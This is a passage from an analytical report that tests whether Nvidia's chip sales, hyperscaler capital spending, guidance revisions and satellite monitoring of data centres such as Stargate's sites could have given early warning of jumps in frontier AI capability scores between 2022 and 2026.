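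A two-quarter window makes success easier again, because a warning in either quarter counts. If a meaningless signal is on in 6 of the 12 quarters that can be scored, all three jumps will have a warning in the window before them 46% of the time, so a warning before every jump would be weak evidence. The number of false alarms is more informative. Four or more of the six warnings would be correct by luck 12% of the time, but five would be correct less than 1% of the time. At the longer delay, five or more would be correct by luck 20% of the time.

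These are the odds for one signal. When several are compared, the best performer will look better than it is. If six unrelated signals each have a 7% chance of a perfect match, there is a 35% chance that at least one achieves it.

### The trend line as a rival forecaster

A signal also has to forecast better than the simplest alternative, which is to extend a straight line through past ECI scores. Epoch AI tested its eight growth curves by predicting later models from earlier ones, and the same test can be run on straight lines. It shows how accurate a straight line can be and when it fails.

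In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, five models set new records between March 2023 and June 2024, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A straight line through their scores predicts a top score of 129.8 on 17 December 2024. OpenAI released o1 that day, and it scored 142.7, about 13 points above the line.

The next three models to set a record were o1-mini, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released by the end of March 2025. A straight line through their scores gives 155.4 for 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1, and 162.6 for 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. An error of less than half a point over more than a year is partly luck, given the uncertainty in the scores. The test also benefits from hindsight, because the ECI dates from 2025 and nobody could have drawn the first line in June 2024. Still, once reasoning models had arrived, a forecaster could have predicted the level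 of the frontier from three scores, without any economic data.

This makes late 2024 the most important test by far, because the trend line failed then. Early warning of Q4 2025 would be much less useful, because the frontier ended that quarter almost exactly where the line put it. But the line doesn't predict the timing of jumps, since it rises by about 3.6 points every quarter and so never forecasts a gain of 5. It amounts to a forecast of "no jump" every quarter, which is right in 10 quarters out of 13. A signal could still add something by identifying the quarters in which several months of progress would arrive together.

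### The common scoring rule

Nobody can state a rule in advance for jumps that have already happened. The nearest substitute is a simple rule with nothing to adjust, applied to every signal in the same way:

1. **Warning.** Growth is the percentage change from the previous quarter, using quarterly averages for monthly and daily series. A quarter with faster growth than the one before gives a warning. For API prices, a faster fall counts.
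2. **Date.** The warning belongs to the calendar quarter in which the figure became public. Spending in July to September that a company reports in late October gives a warning in Q4.
3. **Short window.** The warning is correct if a jump occurs in either of the next two quarters.
4. **Long window.** A second score counts jumps four to six quarters after the warning. This is near the middle of the delay of nine months to two years between a chip order and the model it makes possible.
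5. **Result.** The score consists of the share of warnings that were correct, the share of jumps that had a warning, and the noise-to-signal ratio. The share of correct warnings has to beat 5 in 12 for the short window and 7 in 11 for the long one. If a signal's record is shorter, the base rate has to come from the quarters it covers.

The short window suits signals that might reflect inside knowledge, such as rental prices or hiring, while the long window suits chip orders and construction. If a signal does well only in the wrong window, the result is probably due to chance.

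The rule treats a tiny increase in growth the same as an enormous one, so it will produce many warnings. It also doesn't adjust for seasons, although companies may spend or hire more at certain times of year. Kaminsky and colleagues avoided seasonal effects by using the change over 12 months. The same measure is useful for any AI series with a strong seasonal pattern, but only as a check, because it reacts more slowly.

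Any result that depends on Q4 2025 deserves little weight, since that quarter barely passed the threshold. Without it, the base rates fall to 3 in 12 and 4 in 11.

### Why the count needs case histories

Three jumps are enough to rule out some signals. A series that slowed throughout the first half of 2024 gave no early warning of the largest advance on record. A planner also can't use a series that gives a warning in most quarters if few of those warnings are correct, although how many false alarms are tolerable depends on their consequences.

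Catching all three jumps doesn't establish that a signal is good. A signal that catches only 37% of jumps would catch all three about one time in twenty. If late 2024 counts as one event, leaving two jumps, a signal that catches only 22% would catch both about as often. More frequent data, such as weekly share prices, would not help much, because the roughly 170 weeks in those 13 quarters contain the same three jumps.

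Case histories can supply some of what the count leaves out. They can show whether the company that spent the money also released the better model, whether the chips arrived early enough to train it, and how large the surge was. They can also reveal a lead of a few weeks, which is too short to appear in quarterly figures, and whether anyone at the time read the signal as a warning. GPT-4 falls outside the 13 quarters, so it can be studied only this way.

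A case history is more prone to hindsight bias than a count, because the researcher starts with a jump and looks for something that changed before it. The best protection is to examine quiet periods just as closely. The frontier hardly moved between GPT-4's release and the end of March 2024, so a signal's history should include any surge in spending or hiring during those twelve months, as well as any in the summer before o1.

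## Chip sales

Chip sales have a long public record, and their biggest surge began in the year after GPT-4, a quiet one for AI capability. Anyone who claims that chip sales forecast capability has to explain that year as well as the later jumps.

### What the public figures measure

Nvidia reports its data centre revenue each quarter, along with a forecast of the whole company's revenue for the next quarter. Nvidia forecasts cautiously. It forecast $65.0 billion for the quarter to January 2026, and revenue came to $68.1 billion. In each of the next three quarters, revenue exceeded the forecast by 5% to 7%, so a forecast slightly above or below trend means little.

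Xinhua puts the forecast for the quarter to January 2027 at about $130 billion, 12% more than the quarter before. However, secwatch.observer notes that the quarter has an extra week, which alone adds about 8%, so anyone scoring that quarter will need to compare weekly sales.

Earlier data come from Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, publishes its revenue every month, and South Korea publishes monthly export figures. Korean exports matter because AI chips need large amounts of fast memory. Soto and colleagues estimate that two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, and most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI chips. However, the Korean series in their data file tracks export prices, which can rise simply because memory is scarce.

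This section scores Nvidia's revenue because it isolates data centre chips better than the Asian figures do. TSMC also makes phone chips, and memory goes into almost every electronic device. At best, the Asian figures cover the same chips a few months before Nvidia sells them. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes estimates of AI chips' share of the world's advanced chip-making capacity, but they cover only 2024 and 2025.

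Epoch AI also estimates how many chips each company sells and who owns them. Most companies don't disclose unit sales, so Epoch AI derives its counts for Nvidia and AMD from revenue, and they are not evidence independent of it. Forecasters also couldn't have used the sales data to predict any of the three jumps, because Epoch AI didn't release it until January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

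### How far revenue departs from compute

Nvidia's data centre revenue was 68% higher in the four quarters to January 2026 than in the previous four. Epoch AI estimates that the compute installed worldwide in 2025, from all manufacturers, was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024. A forecaster who used revenue as a stand-in for compute would have badly underestimated the growth in compute.

Most of the difference comes from better chips. Nvidia's Blackwell generation brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia posts record data center revenue*. A year later, a newer Blackwell chip, the B300, accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the older H100 for less than a tenth. While customers switch generations, growth in the compute they buy can speed up even as revenue growth slows.

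Higher prices have the opposite effect, because they raise revenue without adding compute. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose from 64.6% in the quarter to April 2023 to 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia therefore took in $2.82 of revenue per dollar of direct cost at the start and $3.97 at the end. Part of that rise came from selling relatively fewer gaming chips, so the increase is an upper limit on the effect of pricing.

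Nvidia's split of sales between hyperscalers and other buyers looks more useful than the total, but Nvidia can revise it after publication. Nvidia first reported hyperscale sales of $33.8 billion for the quarter to January 2026, then raised the figure to $42.2 billion after moving one company into that group. In the following quarter, growth in hyperscale sales rose from 11% to 12% in the original figures, which counts as a warning under the common rule, but fell from 20% to 2% in the revised figures.

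### The score

The table lists each revenue figure under the calendar quarter when Nvidia published it. The figures up to January 2024 come from YCharts' *NVIDIA Corp (NVDA)* (2025), and the later ones come from Nvidia. A warning means revenue growth was faster than in the previous quarter.

| Published | Quarter to | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth | Warning? | ECI gain in the quarter of publication |
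|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | Jan 2022 | 3.3 | +11% | No | – |
| Q2 2022 | Apr 2022 | 3.8 | +15% | Yes | – |
| Q3 2022 | Jul 2022 | 3.8 | +1% | No | – |
| Q4 2022 | Oct 2022 | 3.8 | +1% | No | – |
| Q1 2023 | Jan 2023 | 3.6 | −6% | No | About +7.2 (GPT-4) |
| Q2 2023 | Apr 2023 | 4.3 | +18% | Yes | 0.0 |
| Q3 2023 | Jul 2023 | 10.3 | +141% | Yes | 0.0 |
| Q4 2023 | Oct 2023 | 14.5 | +41% | No | 0.0 |
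| Q1 2024 | Jan 2024 | 18.4 | +27% | No | +0.3 |
| Q2 2024 | Apr 2024 | 22.6 | +23% | No | +3.5 |
| Q3 2024 | Jul 2024 | 26.3 | +16% | No | **+6.6** |
| Q4 2024 | Oct 2024 | 30.8 | +17% | Yes | **+6.0** |
| Q1 2025 | Jan 2025 | 35.6 | +16% | No | +2.0 |
| Q2 2025 | Apr 2025 | 39.1 | +10% | No | +2.9 |
| Q3 2025 | Jul 2025 | 41.1 | +5% | No | +2.5 |
| Q4 2025 | Oct 2025 | 51.2 | +25% | Yes | **+5.1** |
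| Q1 2026 | Jan 2026 | 62.3 | +22% | No | +3.5 |
| Q2 2026 | Apr 2026 | 75.2 | +21% | No | +3.9 |
| Q3 2026 | Jul 2026 | 89.0 | +18% | No | 0.0 by 13 August |
| Q4 2026 | Oct 2026 | 107.6 | +21% | Yes | – |

In the short window, chip sales predicted none of the three jumps. They gave four warnings between Q1 2023 and Q4 2025, and no jump followed any of them within two quarters, so the noise-to-signal ratio is infinite. A signal unrelated to jumps that gave four warnings would do equally badly 7% of the time, which is too often to conclude that slowing sales predict jumps.

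The long window suits chip sales better, and the results look better too:

| | Short window | Long window |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Base rate | 5 in 12 | 7 in 11 |
| Jumps with a warning | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | Infinite | 0.58 |

But luck could easily produce the long-window result. A meaningless signal that gave four warnings would get at least three right 53% of the time and catch all three jumps about half the time. The warning for the Q4 2025 jump came from a tiny rise in growth, from 16.4% to 17.1%. If that doubtful Q4 2025 jump is excluded, two of the four warnings are correct, against a base rate of 4 in 11.

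Growth over 12 months, the check for seasonal effects, does no better. Two of its six warnings are correct in the short window, and four of six in the long one. Neither result meaningfully beats the base rate.

Two warnings are still open. The first is from Q4 2025, and its long window runs from Q4 2026 to Q2 2027. The second came from Nvidia's November 2026 report. Given the record so far, neither should change anyone's estimate much.

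### From GPT-4 to the boom

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so it must have used chips that Nvidia sold before the boom. Nvidia's data centre revenue was nearly flat through most of 2022. Guru3D's *Nvidia releases fourth quarter and fiscal year 2023 financial results* shows that revenue then fell 6% in the last quarter Nvidia reported before GPT-4's release. Chip sales that winter gave no reason to expect a large step in capability.

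Sales did speed up earlier, with quarterly growth rising from 8% to 16% and then 24% during 2021. The two increases gave warnings six and five quarters before GPT-4, which fits the delay between buying chips and releasing a model. The next warning, in Q2 2022, was false in the long window. Few benchmark results exist from before 2023, so it is hard to tell how unusual GPT-4 was.

The boom became public on 24 May 2023, when Nvidia (2023) forecast revenue of $11.0 billion for the next quarter, 53% above the $7.19 billion it had just reported. The reported figure also beat the $6.53 billion that analysts had expected, according to Patrizio in *Nvidia Q1 FY24 results*. In the following quarter, data centre revenue alone reached $10.3 billion, more than double the quarter before.

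This surge came six months after ChatGPT and ten weeks after GPT-4. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attributed the demand to companies racing to put generative AI into their products. By his account, the orders followed the models.

Chip sales kept rising while frontier AI capability stayed flat. Nvidia (2024) reported data centre revenue of $18.4 billion for the quarter to January 2024, up 409% in a year. A safety team that went on alert in May 2023 would have waited almost sixteen months for the next jump in capability, o1-mini.

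### Whether the boom led to the 2024 acceleration

A delay of sixteen months is plausible because buyers still had to receive, install and use the chips. A delay of less than eleven months, from the forecast to the trend break that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, is also plausible. But the expected delay runs from nine months to two years, so almost any acceleration in 2024 or early 2025 would have fitted that range.

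OpenAI, which made the jump, did receive far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 400,000 a year later. Some of that hardware probably arrived after OpenAI had trained o1, but the increase is still a reason to think the boom in chip sales mattered.

Other large buyers did not make the same jump. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* cites estimates that Microsoft and Meta each received 150,000 H100s in 2023. Meta's best model of 2024, Llama 3.1-405B, scored 129.0, nearly 14 points below o1. The comparison is imperfect because Meta also uses many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements. Still, a large purchase of chips wasn't enough to produce the same jump.

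Models without reasoning training offer a better test because developers trained them during the same boom. If extra compute alone had caused the jumps in late 2024, these models should have jumped too. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the best score among them rose by 2.7 points in Q3 2024 and by 2.5 in each of the next two quarters, all well short of 5 points.

However, these models did improve faster than before. Their best score rose by 11 points in the year after Claude 3 Opus was released in February 2024, after barely rising in the year before. More chips could well explain such a broad, gradual improvement. Some of the difference between the two years comes from GPT-4's unusual lead, because rivals made considerable progress in 2023 without setting a record. For example, Anthropic's best score rose by 7 points between Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 Opus.

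Most likely, the boom in chip sales helped raise the general pace of progress and gave researchers more room to experiment, while the new training method behind o1 produced most of the jump. A forecaster could have used chip sales to predict that developers would soon have more compute, but not whether anyone would find such a method.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with far fewer chips than its American rivals, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, five weeks after o1. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, against 142.7 for o1 and 136.6 for o1-mini. Nvidia's shares fell sharply the following week as investors reconsidered how many chips AI needed.

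DeepSeek built R1 by further training the base version of its V3 model, mainly with reinforcement learning. Less than a month earlier, V3 had scored 133.1. Further training of the same base model therefore added 6.6 points, about as much as the whole frontier gained in Q3 2024. The 90% intervals for the two scores don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be noise.

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections to comply with US export rules. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* suggests that roughly 1 million H100-equivalents were produced in 2023, and DeepSeek's chips were equal to about 0.2% of that total. No one could have noticed a purchase that small from Nvidia's accounts.

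DeepSeek's total stock was larger, because a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. The company did not disclose the total when it released R1, but outside estimates in early 2025 reached about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions for the Chinese market. Even if every chip had matched an H100, the total would have been an eighth of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's ownership data are little help in estimating individual Chinese developers' stocks, because it assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a single group.

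R1 is strong evidence that a company can get close to the frontier with relatively few chips once a method is known to work. It is weaker evidence that few chips are enough to discover the method, because OpenAI had already shown that reasoning training worked, and finding a method usually takes more failed experiments than reproducing one. The largest chip buyers may therefore still be the most likely source of the next jump, but a forecaster who watches only them could miss how quickly others will follow.

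### Who gets the chips

World chip sales would track the frontier only loosely even if compute were all that mattered, because most chips aren't used to develop frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, so when Microsoft buys a chip, sales figures don't show whether OpenAI will train a model on it or a bank will use it to detect fraud.

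Chip ownership is also a poor guide to capability. At the end of 2025, Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents and OpenAI used about 1.7 million, but Meta's best released model at the time scored 133.0, about 22 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro.

The leading developers can also gain compute faster than the industry as a whole. In 2025 the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled and OpenAI's roughly quadrupled, so OpenAI's share rose by about a third. Sales figures could not show that shift or Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1. The site holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic was probably using a little over 1 million at the end of 2025, so the contract could raise its compute by more than a quarter.

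A better series would track the compute each developer uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes such a dataset, which includes compute for research, training and serving customers. The OpenAI data is based largely on three year-end figures for electrical capacity, from 2023 to 2025, and annual figures can't show in which quarter a surge occurred.

Chip sales may become more closely tied to frontier AI development. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading developers that together start with 20% of the world's compute and increase their share by a third each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than chip production, and a change in Nvidia's sales would affect them much more directly than it did in 2023.

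## Capital spending and data centre announcements

The hyperscalers own most of the world's AI chips and also pay for buildings, cooling and power. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google spent about 65% of its infrastructure money on servers and networking equipment in the third quarter of 2026, and 35% on data centres. Because buildings take longer than servers to put in place, capital spending could in principle give earlier warning than chip sales.

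### Plans, guidance, spending and working capacity

News reports often mix up four quantities. An announced plan covers several years and may depend on permits and loans that the company doesn't have yet. Guidance is the company's own forecast of its capital spending for the year, updated every quarter. Reported spending is what the company has paid or taken on under leases. Capacity in service is the chips that are running, which are the only ones a developer can use to train a model.

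| Amount | Example | Distance from running chips |
|---|---|---|
| Announced plan | Stargate: $500 billion, over 9 gigawatts by 2029 | Years, if the project survives |
| Guidance | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft: $720–740 billion for 2026 | Months to years |
| Reported spending | The same four: over $210 billion in Q3 2026 | Months for servers, longer for new buildings |
| Capacity in service | Stargate's Abilene site: 0.3 gigawatts in April 2026 | None |

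OpenAI announced Stargate, a data centre project with the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, in January 2025. Fifteen months later, only its site in Abilene, Texas, was operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the cost of that site at $31.2 billion by November 2026, about 6% of Stargate's planned spending.

Totals for reported spending vary by source. For 2025, the investment company Vanguard gives $416 billion, Voronoi gives $448 billion, and Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* gives nearly half a trillion. Microsoft counts finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases, while Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Oracle count only cash. Epoch AI therefore builds its own total from cash payments and new finance leases in the companies' filings. Comparing one organisation's figure for last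 year with another's for this year could show a surge that did not happen.

### How much announced capacity arrived on time

The energy research firm Currence tracks 777 announced data centre sites of more than 50 megawatts. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports that developers have announced about 190 gigawatts since 2024, with about 16 gigawatts due to open in 2026. By July, Currence could find construction under way on only about 5 of those 16 gigawatts. It expected 30% to 50% of the year's capacity to be late, which looks optimistic. More than two-thirds of the capacity had no visible work in July, and construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, so those sites were very unlikely to open by December.

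The record for 2025 was better but still poor. More than a quarter of the expected data centre capacity missed its completion date, and developers quietly postponed another 10% of projects. A separate satellite survey, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, found signs of delay at 40% of sites, although the companies denied it.

Stargate's seven US sites are at very different stages. The planned sizes come from Epoch AI's April 2026 review.

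| Site | Planned size (gigawatts) | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Probably complete by November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | No computing power online in July 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Fuel supply in doubt |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | No computing power online in July 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Waiting for approval of its grid connection in October 2026 |
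| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundations in April 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Some cleared land in April 2026 |

The builder Crusoe finished the first buildings at Abilene very quickly, about a year after starting on the structure. It planned to finish the third and fourth in March 2026, but they were still not online in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Epoch AI says they came online in late May. Either way, the delay was a few months.

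The New Mexico site has a more serious problem because the state's Land Office blocked its planned gas pipeline in March 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that the project could slip by one or two years (cited in ServerNews, *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные*, 2026). In September, Oracle sent the developer a notice of force majeure, meaning events outside a party's control, over the energy delays (Wheatley, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, 2026). The Wisconsin site may also miss its planned start in the second half of 2027 (ServerNews, *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети*, 2026).

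Other projects stall before construction begins. Stan (2026) reports in *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision* that a freeze on permits in Texas could push Chevron's final decision on a gas-powered data centre for Microsoft into 2027. Before Stargate, OpenAI had hoped to build a $100 billion, 5-gigawatt site with Microsoft, but BeBeez reports that the talks failed in 2024.

The Stargate announcements have a poor record as warnings. No jump followed in the two quarters after the January 2025 announcement, and none had appeared four to six quarters later in scores up to mid-August 2026. OpenAI and its partners named five more sites in September 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and the doubtful jump of Q4 2025 came within three months. That counts as a correct warning, but the new sites can't have caused the jump because none had working capacity even in April 2026.

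### The record of reported spending

The best long series of capital spending is annual, so this test is much coarser than the one for chip sales, which has four readings a year. The table below uses figures from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* and shows growth over 12 months, the scoring rule's check for seasonal effects.

| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Growth | Published | Warning? | Jump in the next two quarters? | Jump four to six quarters later? |
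|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 131 | +35% | Q1 2022 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% | Q1 2023 | No | No | Yes |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% | Q1 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% | Q1 2025 | Yes | No | None by 13 August 2026 |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% | Q1 2026 | Yes | None by 13 August 2026 | Open |
| 2026 (estimate) | 777 | +87% | Q1 2027 | Likely | Open | Open |

GPT-4 was a clear miss, since growth in capital spending slowed in 2022 and spending fell slightly in 2023. The annual figures then gave no warning in early 2024, two quarters before o1-mini. They did give warnings in 2025 and 2026, but no jump has followed either so far. This is weak evidence against the signal, because only one of the four short windows contains a jump, and a meaningless signal with two warnings would miss it half the time.

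Annual totals also obscure when spending began to rise. Epoch AI fitted a growth curve to quarterly spending from Q2 2023 to Q4 2025 and found that it grew 72% a year, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%, so the flat period ended in mid-2023. A forecaster who noticed the change in reports from the second half of that year and expected a jump in AI capability four to six quarters later would have correctly predicted the one in late 2024.

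That is the best result for capex, but it is only one event. It also isn't independent of the boom in Nvidia's sales, since the hyperscalers were buying many of those chips. Few people saw at the time how large the change was. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) notes that analysts entered 2024 expecting capex to grow by about 20%, but it grew by more than 50%.

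Since then, spending has grown too steadily to help much in predicting when jumps will occur. It has followed a trend of 72% a year, or about 14.5% a quarter, through three quarters with jumps and eight without. In February 2026, Epoch AI extended this trend to forecast spending of $155.1 billion for the first quarter. It later reported that the companies had spent $156.1 billion, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. The forecast was within 1% of the actual figure, so the actual figure added almost no new information.

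Growth sped up in the middle of 2026. Fitzgerald's figures for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft imply spending of about $133 billion in the first quarter and $172 billion in the second, a rise of 29%. Goldman (2026) also puts the first quarter at just over $130 billion. The companies published their second-quarter figures in the third quarter, so the scoring rule dates the warning to the third quarter, with a short window that runs to March 2027. Spending rose another 22% in the third quarter, but growth had slowed, so this gives no new warning. The companies' guidance implies spending of roughly $205–225 billion in the last quarter, so another warning in early 2027 is unlikely unless they exceed that guidance.

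The availability of funding may soon affect the pace of capital spending more than research progress does. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' cash capex has grown by 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%, and that at these rates capex would equal operating cash flow around Q3 2026. By Fitzgerald's count, the cash the four largest had left after capex fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. If lenders become more cautious, capex could slow sharply even while the developers' research is going well.

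### Revisions to guidance

A company that learns of a promising result may raise its spending plans before the money goes out. Revisions to guidance could therefore reveal inside knowledge sooner than spending does. The recent ones look like this:

| Published | Revision | Size | Jump in the next two quarters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | Alphabet's guidance for 2025, from $75 billion to $85 billion | +13% | Yes |
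| Q4 2025 | Analysts' forecast for 2026, from $465 billion to $527 billion | +13% | No |
| Q1 2026 | Four companies' first guidance for 2026, over $640 billion | About +21% on the analysts' forecast | None by 13 August |
| Q2 2026 | $695–725 billion | +11% | Open |
| Q3 2026 | $720–745 billion | +3% | Open |
| Q4 2026 | $720–740 billion | Slightly down | Open |

The Alphabet figures come from News Sniffer's *Big tech has spent $155bn on AI this year*, and the analysts' forecasts come from Goldman Sachs. Fitzgerald gives the company totals for January, July and October. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the first-quarter edition of the same series, gives the April total.

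Upward revisions came five times in a row, and a signal that is nearly always present can't predict jumps in capability better than the base rate does. Analysts' forecasts have the same problem, because they were far too low at the start of both 2024 and 2025 and had to rise in both years regardless of progress in the laboratories.

The size of a revision could be more useful than its direction. The largest revision came at the start of 2026, just before the 6.6-point rise between February and April. Although that rise straddled two quarters and doesn't count as a jump, it is the most suggestive case in the table. But OpenAI made all three models that set records in those weeks, while Google and Amazon had the highest spending guidance. Strong demand for existing models also explains the revision at least as well as inside knowledge does.

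Small revisions to spending guidance mean very little. In early February 2026, estimates of the same guidance ranged from just over $630 billion in Fortune (2026) to about $650 billion in Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026), a spread as large as the July revision. The October cut was even smaller. Microsoft lowered its guidance by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, not because it had lost confidence in AI.

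### Why dollars are a poor measure of compute

Part of the growth in capex pays for higher prices. TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies, including four in China, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, a difference of about $96 billion, partly because of prepayments and higher equipment prices. Prepayments add no compute until the equipment arrives. By April 2026, component costs had replaced lack of capacity as the main complaint on the hyperscalers' earnings calls, according to Platformonomics.

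Power supply can also raise a data centre's cost. Cleanview estimates that a typical data centre shell with power, but without chips, costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt. Crusoe's chief executive gives a figure of $19.2 billion per gigawatt for his company's sites, which include their own gas plants. The extra $8–10 billion may bring a site into service sooner, but it doesn't buy more chips.

Better chips, by contrast, make spending understate the growth in compute, as they do with Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene come to about $31,000 per H100-equivalent. For the Shackelford site, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 3.6 million H100-equivalents for $53 billion, or about $15,000 each. If that projection holds, a dollar spent there will buy about twice as much compute as at Abilene.

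Some spending never appears in the capex of the company that will use the site, or appears years late. Meta owns a 20% share of two data centre projects expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying to lease them in 2028 and 2029. Capex totals also include much that has little to do with AI. Amazon's capex rose 44% in the third quarter of 2026, but spending at its cloud division rose only 18%. Part of that gap may come from leases that only the company total includes.

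### Permits and satellite images

Data centre construction leaves physical evidence that doesn't depend on prices or accounting. Chips produce so much heat that a large site needs rows of chillers or fans outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI counts this equipment, estimates how much computing power it could cool, and checks the estimate against permits and company statements.

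Epoch AI notes that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice its estimate, depending on fan speed. Its estimates have been within a factor of 1.5 where it had another figure for comparison. Low-resolution images arrive about every three days, but sharp ones come irregularly, so a date can be off by weeks.

At Abilene, workers began clearing the land around the end of May 2024, nearly eight months before OpenAI announced Stargate. Crusoe applied for a permit for a 360-megawatt gas plant five months before the announcement. The first building went into service in late September 2025, sixteen months after the clearing began. Before the announcement, someone watching the site would have known roughly how large it was and when it might open.

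Satellite images can also show when a company's claim is wrong. In January 2026, Elon Musk said xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, was running at one gigawatt. Epoch AI found cooling for only about 350 megawatts and expected the site to reach one gigawatt in May, according to 3DTested. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* later listed 239 megawatts of computing power at the time of Musk's claim and 946 megawatts by mid-June. Musk's claim was therefore about five months early, and the satellite forecast was off by a few weeks at most.

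Satellite images can't show whether the chips in a finished building are switched on. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four buildings at Abilene were running. After a post by Oracle implied that only two were, Epoch cut its estimate of the site's power from 0.6 gigawatts to 0.3. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats images as an independent check to combine with permits and company statements.

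Epoch AI's public database is too new to be judged fairly against the three jumps, but it can be used to estimate a developer's future compute. The Abilene data centre grew from an estimated 127,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 to about 1 million in November 2026, and OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 was about 1.7 million. An outsider could have predicted most of that growth to within a few months.

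### Whether a developer's build-up came before its own next model

World totals mix developers that are gaining compute with those that aren't, so it is fairer to compare each developer's build-up with its own models. The scores below come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Build-up or training run | Model | Released | ECI | Compared with the frontier just before | Compared with the developer's previous generation |
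|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: Colossus 1, July 2024 | Grok 3 | April 2025 | 139.1 | −5.6 | +8.3 |
| xAI: Colossus 1, enlarged | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | −0.6 | +5.9 |
| xAI: Colossus 2, October 2025 | Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | −4.1 | +5.2 |
| Meta: chips bought in 2023 and 2024 | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | −11.6 | +4.1 |
| OpenAI: very large training run | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
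| OpenAI: smaller training run | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Anthropic: Indiana site, June 2025 | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | +0.8 | +4.8 |

**xAI.** Colossus 1 opened in July 2024 with 100,000 H100s, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. xAI built it to train Grok 3, which Musk hoped to release by December (Fortune, 2024). Epoch AI dates the model to April 2025. Grok 3 was much better than Grok 2, and Grok 4 nearly reached the frontier a year after the site opened. A forecaster watching the site could have predicted that xAI would catch up.

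In September 2025, xAI's Colossus 1 was still the largest single cluster in full operation, excluding Google's linked sites, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). Yet xAI's Grok 4 was three points behind GPT-5, so predicting from cluster size that xAI would lead would have been a mistake.

Colossus 2 has helped xAI less so far. Musk said Grok 5 would begin training there in September 2025, according to Particle.news' *Musk Unveils Colossus 2, a Gigawatt-Scale xAI Supercomputer to Train Grok 5*. Epoch AI's data still included no Grok 5 by mid-August 2026, when xAI's newest model, Grok 4.6, was six points behind the frontier. By then xAI was sharing the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so the site's size no longer showed how much compute xAI had for itself.

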